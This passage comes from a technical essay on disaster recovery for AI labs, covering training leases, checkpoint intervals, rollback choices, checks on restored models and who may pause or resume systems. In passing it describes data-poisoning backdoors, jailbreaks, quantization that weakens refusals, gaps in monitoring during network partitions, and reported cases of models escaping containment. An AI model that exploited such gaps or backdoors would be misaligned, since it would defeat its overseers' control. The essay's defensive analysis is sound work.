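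A lab can fix this by adding a second condition to the loop, so that a learner takes another step only while its site holds a valid lease. With a 30-minute lease and 20-second steps, a cut-off learner could take about 90 more steps. It would then save an encrypted checkpoint and pause. When the link returned, it would send no updates until the lab readmitted it. Without that last rule, the learner that had trained alone the longest could have the most influence on the merged model, because the synchronizer gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since their last update.

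Meta's method would probably stop a cut-off replica even without a lease, since each replica has to check in with the consensus service before every step. PyTorch's system similarly uses a quorum to rule out split-brain. But both identify which machines can still work together, not which ones the lab can still monitor. If a network break left the consensus service and most of the replicas on one side and the monitor on the other, training would continue unmonitored.

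The lab should also make training depend on a minimum set of working safety functions, however many learners survive. With a quorum of one, a run could lose seven of eight sites, along with the evaluation suite and the monitor, and continue without a pause. Under the older method, each failure forced a restart, which gave someone a chance to ask whether the safety functions were working. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation "before continuing" a reinforcement learning run would also miss this case, because the run never stops. The lease signers already check the safety functions at each renewal, so they can enforce the minimum by letting the surviving sites' leases expire.

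### How often to save a checkpoint

When no working copy of the model survives, the lab has to return to a stored checkpoint. A formula that John Young published in 1974 finds the interval between saves that minimizes the total time lost to saving checkpoints and to redoing work done since the last one.

Let C be the time that training stops for each save, M the average time between failures and T the time between saves. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of work. This happens once every M, so the fraction lost to failures is T/(2M). The total waste is

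C/T + T/(2M)

Waste is lowest where the slope of this curve is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives T = √(2CM)

With a 10-second save and 18 minutes (1,080 seconds) between failures, T is √(2 × 10 × 1,080), or about 147 seconds. At that interval, saving and lost work each waste about 6.8% of the time. This matches Foreman's rule of thumb that the work lost in a crash should roughly equal the time spent writing checkpoints. The formula leaves out restart time, which doesn't depend on how often the lab saves.

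Faster saves reduce the waste. Foreman measured a 232-gigabyte checkpoint of a model with 20 billion parameters. Training stopped for 23.6 seconds when it had to wait for the whole write, but for only 5.4 seconds when the software first copied the checkpoint to the machines' main memory and then wrote it to storage in the background. At Meta's failure rate, the shorter pause would reduce the best interval between saves from 226 seconds to 108 and the total waste from about 21% to 10%. Background writing needs limits, because Foreman found that when too many machines wrote at once, the traffic interfered with training and brought down the whole job.

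Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes but writes a checkpoint to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. It can do this because a failed replica recovers from a healthy one. The run returns to the stored checkpoint only if the entire system fails, so the relevant M is the time between these much rarer failures.

Losing a site is rarer still. If the chance is 1% a year, M is 100 years, and a 10-second save gives an interval of nearly three days. But an off-site copy made in the background hardly interrupts training, so C is close to zero and the formula gives an interval close to zero too. In practice, the speed of the network limits how often the lab can copy. The formula also counts only computing time and leaves out other benefits of a recent copy, such as letting the lab erase a threatened site early.

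### Copying checkpoints off-site

A full checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone. A common arrangement uses 14 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the working copy, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. At that rate, a model with one trillion parameters would need 14 terabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabits per second would send in about 19 minutes. Foreman's checkpoint is a little smaller, at 11.6 bytes per parameter.

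The lab can't use a copy until all of it has arrived. If the lab starts a copy every hour and each takes 19 minutes to arrive, the noon copy arrives at 12:19 and the next at 1:19. If the site burns down at 1:18, the latest complete copy holds the run as it was at noon, and the lab loses 78 minutes of training. At the earlier price of $120,000 an hour, that is $156,000. Hourly copies therefore can't guarantee a recovery point objective of one hour.

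| Link speed | Time for one copy | Most training lost with hourly copies | Most training lost if each copy starts as soon as the last one ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 3 hours 7 minutes | Hourly copies impossible | 6 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 19 minutes | 79 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 400 gigabits per second | 5 minutes | 65 minutes | 9 minutes |

Copying checkpoints continuously over the 100-gigabit link protects more work than copying them hourly over a link four times as fast. But continuous copying uses the whole link, which the lab may also need for its logs. The lab should send the logs first, because they are smaller and retraining can't recreate them.

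Recovery requires more than one saved checkpoint, because a damaged one would overwrite the last good copy within the hour. Silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong results without reporting an error, can take days to trace. Keeping 24 hourly copies and 30 daily ones, at 14 terabytes each, would take about 756 terabytes, less than the South Korean government lost when a fire destroyed its shared drive.

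A training run spread over several sites already has more recent copies of the model than its stored checkpoints, since each learner holds the whole model and is normally at most a few dozen steps out of date. The lab still needs the stored checkpoints, because a bad update soon reaches every learner. Anyone who seizes a site can also read a learner's copy more easily than an encrypted checkpoint. If a lab wants to use a site only for backup, it should store encrypted checkpoints there and not run a learner.

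### What to save with the weights

To resume a training run, the lab needs the weights, the optimizer state, the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data. With these, the run would continue correctly as far as an engineer could tell, but the lab needs other records to know whether continuing is safe.

| What to save | What could go wrong without it |
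|---|---|
| Position in the training data | The model skips or repeats data, possibly including examples meant to make it safer |
| Training environments, meaning the tasks, tools and scoring programs for reinforcement learning | The run resumes with an old scoring program that rewards cheating |
| Evaluation results and the exact checkpoint each one tested | Nobody knows which copies have passed |
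| Versions of the filters, probes and other safeguards | The lab pairs the model with a probe made for a different version |
| Logs of training and internal use | Nobody can check what the model, or an intruder, did before the loss |

Most of these files are much smaller than 14 terabytes, so the lab can copy them far more often than the weights. Meta already records the data position at every step because its researchers require a run to train on each batch exactly once. After a full restart, the lab needs the position that matches the restored weights, not the newest one. It will also probably have fewer chips, which can change how software divides data into batches. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that produces identical batches for any number of GPUs, as long as the recipe for mixing the data stays the same.

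A run with several learners needs a record of what each one contributed. Decoupled DiLoCo's synchronizer keeps one, called an event tape, which lists the learners that took part in each update and the steps at which learners failed or recovered. Google can reproduce a run bit for bit by replaying the tape, which it built for debugging and for experiments with simulated failures. A lab that discovered an intruder at one site could use the tape to find every update that the site had influenced. In principle, it could also edit the tape to leave the site out and train again from before the intrusion, at roughly the original cost. Either use requires a copy of the tape stored away from the synchronizer's site.

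Keeping a complete record is practical. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published its Olmo 3 model with the data, code, configurations, checkpoints, logs and evaluations. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) used these files to train the 7-billion-parameter version from scratch on Google's chips. Their model matched the original on data that neither had trained on. A frontier lab would keep its record secret, but the same kinds of files should let its own staff rebuild a run after a disaster.

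Foreman recommends writing a small "complete" marker after everything else in a checkpoint, so that nobody loads a half-written one. A lab could hold back the marker until the safety records had arrived too. Its software would then refuse to load a checkpoint without evaluation results or safeguard versions, just as it refuses one with missing weights. If a new checkpoint hasn't been tested yet, the lab should note that in the record.

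### The latest checkpoint or the last evaluated one

Suppose the example lab has lost site A and rented 60,000 replacement chips at the same price. Site C has a copy of the run from 79 minutes before the loss. The last checkpoint to pass a full evaluation is five days old. Returning to the newer copy wastes about $157,000 of training, compared with $14.4 million for the evaluated one.

Resuming from the latest checkpoint costs less and keeps any recent safety training. Rolling back to the evaluated checkpoint gives the lab a model whose capabilities and behavior it already knows. If the loss was an attack, rolling back also discards the training from the days just before it, when an intruder was most likely to have been tampering with the run.

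The lab could test the latest checkpoint before training any further. If testing takes a day, the idle chips cost $2.9 million. If the checkpoint fails, the lab returns to the evaluated one and also loses the $14.4 million. The expected cost of testing first is therefore 2.9 + 14.4p million dollars, where p is the chance of failure, while going straight to the evaluated checkpoint always costs $14.4 million. Testing first is cheaper unless p is above about 80%, so the lab should skip it only if it has strong evidence of tampering. The calculation assumes that the tests would catch a problem, which is doubtful for skilled sabotage.

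Requiring an evaluated checkpoint for all further training would also be stricter than the lab's normal practice. Every training step after the last evaluation normally updates a model that nobody has fully tested, and the lab accepts this because it is watching the run. It makes more sense to require that the lab was still supervising the run when it saved the checkpoint. If the monitor failed at 9 a.m. and the lab lost the site at 1 p.m., the lab should go back to a copy from before 9, losing a little over four hours of training.

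The same test applies when a network break has left two versions of the model. Meta's catch-up rule treats the replicas with the highest step number as healthy, which works when all the replicas belong to one supervised run. After a long break, the version with the most steps may be the one that trained unsupervised, in which case the lab should continue from the other.

| Situation | Checkpoint to return to |
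|---|---|
| A fire or power failure, with supervision working until the end | The latest complete off-site copy |
| The monitor or the logs failed before the site did | The last copy from before that failure |
| Signs of an intruder or of sabotage | The last evaluated copy from before the earliest sign |
| The lab wants to serve the model or use it for internal work | The last evaluated version, with current safeguards |

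The last row is stricter because using a model exposes people and systems to it, while most training does not. Reinforcement learning with real tools belongs in that row too. The lab can resume ordinary pretraining from the latest copy on the same day but block all use of the model until it has passed its tests.

The lab should not automatically restore everything saved with the checkpoint it chooses. If engineers have corrected a scoring program since the checkpoint was saved, the lab should resume training with the corrected version and keep the old one for investigators. It should also repeat any safety training that the older weights lack.

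A lab can make this choice easier by evaluating more often. If it ran a full evaluation every day, it would lose at most about $2.9 million of training by returning to the latest evaluated checkpoint, plus any training done while the latest tests were still running. Even a short set of tests on each daily off-site copy would give the lab more recent checkpoints to consider when it suspects sabotage.

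## Checking a restored model and readmitting a site

If the example lab restores the last version of its model that passed a full evaluation and adds its current filters, it may be running an untested combination. The model passed with the filters in use at the time, and the lab tested the newer filters on a newer model. The lab has to decide how much testing to repeat while customers wait. It also has to decide when a site that was out of contact can rejoin the others.

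### What an evaluation covers

A safety evaluation tests a whole configuration, which includes the weights, the precision at which they are stored, the chips, the serving software that turns the model's calculations into text, the system instructions the lab places before each conversation, and the safeguards. Failover can move the same weights to different chips and software. Rollback can restore old weights, instructions or filters, along with weaknesses the lab has since fixed. Labs' frameworks mostly call for a new evaluation when a model becomes more capable, so these changes would not usually trigger one.

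Faults in serving software can change a model's answers even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It initially affected 0.8% of that model's requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Failover also changes how traffic is spread over servers, but on a much larger scale.

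The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most likely next token, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed it in August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. A lab that restores older serving software could lose a workaround like this without knowing it mattered.

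Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, and the company began investigating late that month. Anthropic reports no unsafe answers, so the case is better evidence that such faults can escape testing than that they are dangerous.

System instructions can also change a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 and made the model flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. A site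 that takes over with last week's instructions may therefore behave differently from the one it replaces. A lab that has just lost a site should also expect a rollback to take at least a day, since OpenAI needed that long without such an emergency.

Model weights can be corrupted without anyone tampering with them. In one of Meta's training runs, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Salpekar and colleagues report that engineers traced those parameters to a server and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Numerical faults interrupted the job 37 times, all from seven machines. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) argues that hardware faults and random noise in the weights may be enough to weaken a model's safety behavior.

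A lab that is short of chips may also want to quantize its model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 versions of six small models. In nine of them, answer quality held roughly steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. An engineer who checked only answer quality would have approved all nine. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, so the effect on a frontier model could be smaller, but a lab would have to test for it.

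Even a faithful copy gives somewhat different results on different chips. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order depends on the chip and the batch size. A small difference can change one token, and every later token depends on that one. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an earlier finding that accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% across 12 arrangements of hardware and batch size. That finding doesn't show whether refusals vary as much.

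Retraining a lost model changes it more than moving it does. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests and recorded which jailbreaks, or prompts designed to get around refusals, worked on each. The results for two models correlated at 0.98 if they came from the same pretraining run and 0.81 if they came from separate runs on the same data, where 1 would be a perfect match. Repeating a run with the same starting weights and data order raised the correlation only to 0.84. These models had a billion parameters or fewer, and nobody has repeated the experiment at frontier size.

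Repeating only the safety training has uncertain results too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) measured a training method's effect on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. One variant reduced reward hacking by 27.7 percentage points on average but made it worse in roughly a fifth of runs. If a lab rolls back a model and then repeats its safety fixes, it has to test the result as a new model.

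### Four checks in order

A lab can run the quickest check first and allow more use of the model as it passes each one. The times below are illustrative, and the permissions are inferred from what each check can detect.

| Check | Time | What the lab may do after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes and signatures | Minutes | Load the model on closed test machines |
| Comparison with stored outputs | 1 hour | Let staff test the model |
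| Short safety suite | 2 hours | Reopen fully, in stages, if this exact configuration has already passed a full evaluation. Offer chat without agents if only the weights have. Otherwise serve nobody |
| Full evaluation | 1 day or more | Open everything, in stages |

A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash completely, so the lab can check a restored file by recalculating its hash and comparing it with the value recorded when the file was saved. A digital signature shows that someone with the lab's signing key approved that value. One machine reading 2 gigabytes a second would take almost two hours to hash a 14-terabyte checkpoint, but 100 machines sharing the work could finish in about 70 seconds.

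The lab should sign a single list of everything in the configuration. If it signed each file separately, someone could pair a genuine model with a genuine but outdated filter, and every signature would be valid. The list also needs a version number, and each site needs to know the lowest number it may still accept. Otherwise a site could accept an old list, whose signature stays valid even after the lab finds a weakness in that configuration.

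Hashes and signatures catch damaged, swapped and outdated files, but not damage that happened before the lab calculated the hash. If Meta had saved a checkpoint after its 32 parameters jumped, the hash would have matched. Hashes and signatures also can't detect a faulty chip or a bug that appears only when the software runs.

The next check compares the restored model's answers to a fixed set of prompts with the original model's answers, which the lab needs to have stored alongside the checkpoint. The lab can't require the answers to be identical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times, gave 80 different answers even though the software always chose the most likely token.

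Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the random numbers that a model uses to choose tokens. A trusted copy of the model then reads the answer under test and works out which token it would have chosen at each point. Usually, more than 98% of the tokens match. Where they differ, the method scores how strongly the trusted copy preferred its own choice, and averages the scores over many tokens. This detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while comparing the models' internal activations needed only two tokens.

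The comparison is less sensitive when the two copies run on different kinds of chip. For one of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, ordinary differences between two Nvidia chips hid a slight change in how randomly the model chose its words. When the chips matched, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A lab should therefore record reference answers on every kind of chip it might move to. The prompts should include harmful requests, because a compressed model can still write well even if it no longer refuses reliably.

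The number format also affects the comparison. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when the batch size changed, a model's predicted probabilities typically fluctuated six to eight times as much in BF16, a common 16-bit format, as in FP16, which keeps more digits. Running the check in a more precise format would make real faults easier to see, but it could miss a fault that occurs only in the format customers use.

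Comparing outputs can't reveal a problem that the trusted copy shares. It also usually tests one server at a time, so it could miss a bug like the one at Anthropic that sent requests to the wrong server.

The short safety suite tests the service from the customer's side. It sends a few thousand harmful and harmless requests and checks that the filters block what they should, banned accounts stay banned, logs reach the monitor and a stop order works. The requests need to come through every route that users take. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's weapons filters were missing for eleven months from its contractors' platforms, which about 50,000 people could use, but worked on its ordinary traffic during that time, so a suite that tested only the main route would have passed.

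The full evaluation adds tests of dangerous capabilities and longer attempts by people to break the safeguards. These testers need to look for new attacks as well as repeat old ones. Chang and colleagues found that two models from the same pretraining run were most vulnerable to the same type of attack 67% of the time, compared with 27% for models from separate runs on the same data.

A full evaluation can be risky because evaluators sometimes turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do. In incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, models running without their cyber safeguards got onto the internet through a misconfigured outside test environment. A lab that has lost its evaluation site may have to build a new test environment in a hurry, so someone should confirm that it is closed off from the internet before loading the model.

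Passing a full evaluation says little about the model once training resumes. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that tests of a model's answers can't guarantee its behavior after even one more training step. The proof uses two layers of a network, W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub>, and a matrix A that has an inverse. Replacing the layers with AW<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub>A<sup>−1</sup> leaves every answer unchanged:

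W<sub>2</sub>A<sup>−1</sup>AW<sub>1</sub> = W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>

But the next training step changes the two versions differently, and someone can choose A so that the updated model gives a forbidden answer. The team also built language models that passed standard safety tests and became harmful after one training step on harmless data. They trained the models to do this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models are so fragile. The result matters most when an intruder may have altered a checkpoint.

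### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the short suite sends 3,000 harmful requests and the restored model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup>. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit:

(1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

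The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

A limit of 0.1% may not be reassuring, because it allows for 10 harmful answers a day if people send the lab 10,000 such requests daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials. A few thousand tests therefore can't show that serious failures are extremely rare, though the filters provide a second layer of protection.

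The trials are also rarely independent. A suite might run each of 150 prompts 20 times. If the correlation between repeated runs of a prompt is 0.5, the 3,000 trials carry about as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or 286, independent ones. This raises the limit about tenfold, to about 1%.

Routing can also make trials depend on each other. In Anthropic's routing bug, once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, the same user's later requests tended to go there too. When the bug affected 0.8% of requests, 500 independent test requests would have had a 98% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once. If all 500 had come from one account and stayed on the same server, the chance would have been 0.8%. Even a request that reached a faulty server might have produced an answer that looked fine.

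The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the tests, but attackers look for requests that get past the model's defenses. If one in 1,000 variations of a harmful request gets through, someone who tries 1,000 of them at random has a 63% chance of success, and someone who learns from each refusal will do better. The lab may also have trained the model on attacks much like those in the suite, in which case the results would overstate its defenses.

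Sometimes nobody has written the relevant test. In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. After the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that serious. It has since added tests for the behavior involved, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

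A lab can reduce this problem by drawing some tests from recent real conversations, where its privacy rules allow, and by taking testers' doubts seriously even when the scores are good. It should also reopen the site gradually and keep testing the live service, as Anthropic decided to do after its three bugs. If the site received only 1% of its normal traffic for the first hour, a failure that the tests missed would reach fewer people before someone noticed it.

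### Readmitting a site

A cut-off site may have kept working after the lab lost contact with it, so passing these tests doesn't make it ready to rejoin. Databases have the same problem after a partition. Engineers first establish when the partition began and ended, then compare the two sides' histories and bring both to one agreed state. Finally, they compensate for mistakes that have already affected the outside world, such as wrong payments, because correcting the database doesn't reverse them.

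Each side can track its history with one counter for every site that can make changes. Suppose that when contact returns, A's ban list includes 41 changes made at A and 17 made at B, while B's list includes 38 made at A and 22 made at B. A's list is missing five changes and B's is missing three, so neither can replace the other. If neither of B's counts had been higher than A's, B could have copied A's list.

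The lab can decide in advance how to reconcile each kind of record. For ban lists, it can keep every ban that appears on either list. This may restore a ban that staff at A had lifted, but a wrongly banned user can appeal, whereas a dangerous user who gets back in may do harm before anyone notices. For agents' permissions, the lab should keep only those that both sides allow. For filters, the site should install the current version rather than a merged one, which nobody would have tested.

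The site's logs need to be reviewed as well as copied. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticized Anthropic over an incident in April 2026 that went undetected for roughly three months. The evaluation transcripts had existed all along, but the company began reviewing them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A readmission plan should therefore state who will read a cut-off site's logs, starting with its agents' logs, and by when.

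The lab also needs to know whether the logs are complete. Each entry can include a hash of the one before, so that removing or changing an entry leaves a mismatch. If A has a copy of the last hash from before the break, the lab can use it to confirm that nobody has altered the earlier entries. Someone who controlled B could still have falsified everything logged afterward. The lab can check for this by comparing the logs with records held elsewhere, such as a bank's list of payments or a customer's copy of a conversation.

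Agents' actions are the hardest to correct. Leases keep A and B from working on the same task at once, but they don't prevent every double payment. If B's agent pays an invoice after its last saved state reached A but before its lease runs out, the agent that A restarts from that state will pay it again.

A lab can prevent many duplicate actions by giving each action a unique number that stays the same when the task restarts. A bank, for example, refuses a second payment with a number it has already processed. Where the outside system doesn't support this, the restarted agent should check whether the action has already happened. Cash machines limit losses by letting customers withdraw only a small amount while the bank's computer is out of reach. The lab could similarly give cut-off agents a spending limit and forbid them to delete anything.

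The lab needs to compensate for whatever remains. It can ask for a refund, restore a deleted file from backup or tell a customer that an agent sent a wrong message. It can't take back a harmful answer, but it can ban the account and warn anyone at risk. The site's agents should stay off until staff have gone through the list, even if its chat service has reopened.

### Training updates made in isolation

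Suppose site B also runs a learner on 5,000 of its chips. When the link breaks, the learner trains for another 30 minutes and stops with about 90 steps of work that no other learner has. The lab can merge that work into the shared model, or discard it and copy the current weights from the other learners.

The case for merging the updates is that the computing is already done and the training data is probably the same as usual. If a digger cut the cable and the lab's own staff were in the building throughout, the updates are unlikely to be worse than those from any other half hour.

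The case for discarding them is that a small amount of bad data can do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in documents designed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger made the model write gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, but with 100 it did not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

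In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the examples used in safety training so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor. Further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor only slowly.

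At three poisoned documents a step, 90 steps would include 270 of them. A 30-minute lease therefore limits how long a learner trains alone but doesn't rule out poisoning. The study did not test averaging models trained by several learners, which might weaken a backdoor that only one of them had learned. But an intruder who controls the machines can alter the weights directly, without poisoning any documents.

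The costs favor discarding the learner's update. At $2 per chip per hour, the learner's half hour cost $5,000. If the lab merged a poisoned update and discovered it five days later, returning to a clean checkpoint would waste $14.4 million of training at site A. Discarding is cheaper if the chance of poisoning is above 5,000 / 14,400,000, or about 0.035%. This leaves out the harm a backdoor could do if nobody ever found it. Discarding loses only the computing, since the lab can train on the same data again under supervision.

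Without a lease, the learner might have trained alone for a week. Its updates would then have cost about $1.7 million, and the threshold would be about 12%. Merging could make sense in that case if the lab's staff had controlled the building throughout and a review of the complete logs found nothing wrong. The lab should then evaluate the merged model, because updates that look harmless separately can do harm together. OpenAI believes this happened when it combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each seemed beneficial when tested individually.

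### Hardware that has been in other hands

How thoroughly the lab should inspect a site depends on who had access to it. If the lab's staff stayed in the building, the usual health checks are enough. If firefighters, salvage crews or movers handled the machines, the lab should check serial numbers against its inventory, look for damage and missing disks, and reinstall all the software, including the firmware.

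Damaged chips can appear to work and still give wrong answers. Soot or a rough journey could leave faults that show up only under load. Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta test that would help find them, a training program that gives exactly the same result every time on a healthy server. Engineers run it on many servers and compare the checkpoints, and a server with a different result is suspect. A short test may miss an occasional fault, so the lab should repeat it for several days before using the machines for training.

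This test would not find a device added to copy data. If a captor had held site C's 10,000 chips, housed eight to a server, the lab could open a random 300 of the 1,250 servers. If it found nothing, it could be 95% confident that at most 10 servers had been altered, but even one might be enough to steal the weights. Opening every server would be slow and might still miss a change that a skilled attacker had hidden inside a component.

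The safest course is never to put unreleased weights on those machines again. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, writing off all 10,000 would cost $300 million, so executives would have a strong reason to accept an inspection that cleared them. The lab could recover much of the value by selling the chips, or by using them on a separate network for work that involves no secret weights or customer data.

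### A site cut off for six hours

Suppose someone cuts site B's cables at 10:00, just after the site has renewed its leases, and the lab's own staff are in the building throughout. Ignoring clock errors, the day could go as follows.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:05 | The agents' credentials expire and their tasks pause |
| 10:30 | The learner saves an encrypted checkpoint and stops. B refuses new ordinary requests |
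| 10:35 | The last ordinary requests finish. Critical users keep a limited service |
| 10:36 | Staff at A restart the agents' tasks from the last saved states they received |
| 13:00 | The lab installs a corrected filter at C, having finished evaluating it that morning |
| 16:00 | The link returns. B sends its logs and histories but receives no lease for ordinary work |
| 16:30 | The monitor has read B's logs |
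| 17:00 | B has installed the corrected filter, and its hashes and outputs match |
| 19:00 | B passes the short safety suite and takes 10% of its normal chat traffic |
| 20:00 | B takes all its normal chat traffic |
| Next morning | B's agents restart |

The monitor can clear its backlog in about half an hour because the leases kept it small. B normally carries three-quarters of the lab's traffic, so its 35 minutes of ordinary service produced as many logs as the whole lab normally does in about 26 minutes. Critical users added about 8 minutes' worth, for a total of about 34. The monitor can read logs 1.5 times as fast as the lab normally produces them, but C is adding new ones at about 31% of the normal rate. Clearing the backlog therefore takes 34 / (1.5 − 0.31), or about 29 minutes. People then have to review whatever the monitor flags, and they should look for anyone who exploited the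 filter's weakness at B after C had received the correction.

B does not need a full evaluation, because the lab has already evaluated the same weights, software and corrected filter on the same kind of chip. The lab discards the learner's 90 steps. Overnight, staff compare the agents' histories at A and B, cancel duplicate payments and write to the customers affected. B's ordinary users have been without its chat service for nearly eight and a half hours, including three after the link returned. The lab could shorten those three hours by preparing the comparisons in advance and running the short suite on more chips.

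If the lab could not establish who had been in the building between 10:00 and 16:00, it would not let B progress past sending its logs. The lab would also withdraw the lease for critical users and move those users to C. No one would discuss a reopening time until an inspection team had reached the site.

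## Assigning decisions and rehearsing the plan

During site B's six-hour outage, the leases stopped the site without anyone giving an order, but people still had to decide when it could reopen. In a worse emergency, they might have to make such decisions while the chief executive is on a plane and the main office has no power.

Labs' published rules on who decides mostly cover the release of new models, when there is time for discussion. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated person makes all final decisions under the Preparedness Framework. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and can speed up its review in an emergency, but leadership can act without it. The board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy names no deputy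 for either of them.

### Who can pause, resume and relax a safeguard

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, so the model kept running until someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. Whatever caused the delay, the person who acknowledges such an alert should have the authority and the means to stop the run.

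A lab should let one person pause a system but require several to resume it, because a mistaken pause does less harm than resuming too early. An unnecessary pause at site A wastes $120,000 an hour, but the lab can end it at any time. A system resumed too early may give someone a harmful answer that nobody can take back.

The number of approvals required also affects how quickly the lab can act. Suppose it names three officers, each with a 20% chance of being out of reach in an emergency. If any one of them can order a pause, the chance that none can be reached is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three had to agree, the chance that at least one was missing would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. That risk of delay would be unacceptable for a pause but tolerable for a restart, since the site is already off. Extra approvals also catch mistakes. If each officer would wrongly approve 10% of unsafe restarts, all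 three would approve only 0.1%.

These figures assume that the officers are independent of one another. But one storm could cut off all three, and three tired people who have heard the same optimistic briefing could make the same mistake. The officers should therefore live in different places and report to different managers.

| Decision | Who can make it | If too few of them are available |
|---|---|---|
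| Pause a site or a model | Any one of the operations, safety and security officers on duty | The leases expire when renewals stop |
| Resume after an outage with a known cause | The operations and safety officers together | The site stays off |
| Resume after a possible intrusion | All three officers | The site stays off |
| Relax a safeguard | The chief executive, the head of safety and a board member together, for up to 24 hours | The safeguard stays as it is |

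These rules are illustrative. If one person can pause the service, an employee with a grudge or an intruder with a stolen login could stop it. The lab can limit the damage by requiring a second officer's approval to stop every site at once.

OpenAI already puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Resuming takes longer. After the September escape, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. It planned to restart the escaped model's training from scratch. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, similarly would have developers pause whenever a model fails certain tests and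 resume only once they reach set safety thresholds.

Relaxing a safeguard needs the most approval because the model then runs with less protection than the lab had judged necessary. In the example lab, relaxing a safeguard means shortening the list of safety functions that the lease signers check. Staff will be tempted to do this to free up computing, since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. A 24-hour limit requires the people who approved the change to review it after they have had time to rest.

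### When people and offices are out of reach

US government agencies have to plan for losing their leaders. Federal continuity guidance distinguishes succession, in which a deputy takes over a post, from devolution, in which staff elsewhere take over the work of a whole office. Agencies are supposed to list several successors, who should not all be based in the same place, and to specify when authority passes to them and when it returns.

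A lab could give each officer two deputies, with no two of the three living near the same site. If an officer doesn't answer on two separate channels within 10 minutes, authority would pass to the next person. Deputies should be able to pause and keep existing limits in place. Only the officer and the first deputy should be able to relax a safeguard, so that a junior employee never inherits that power because everyone else is missing.

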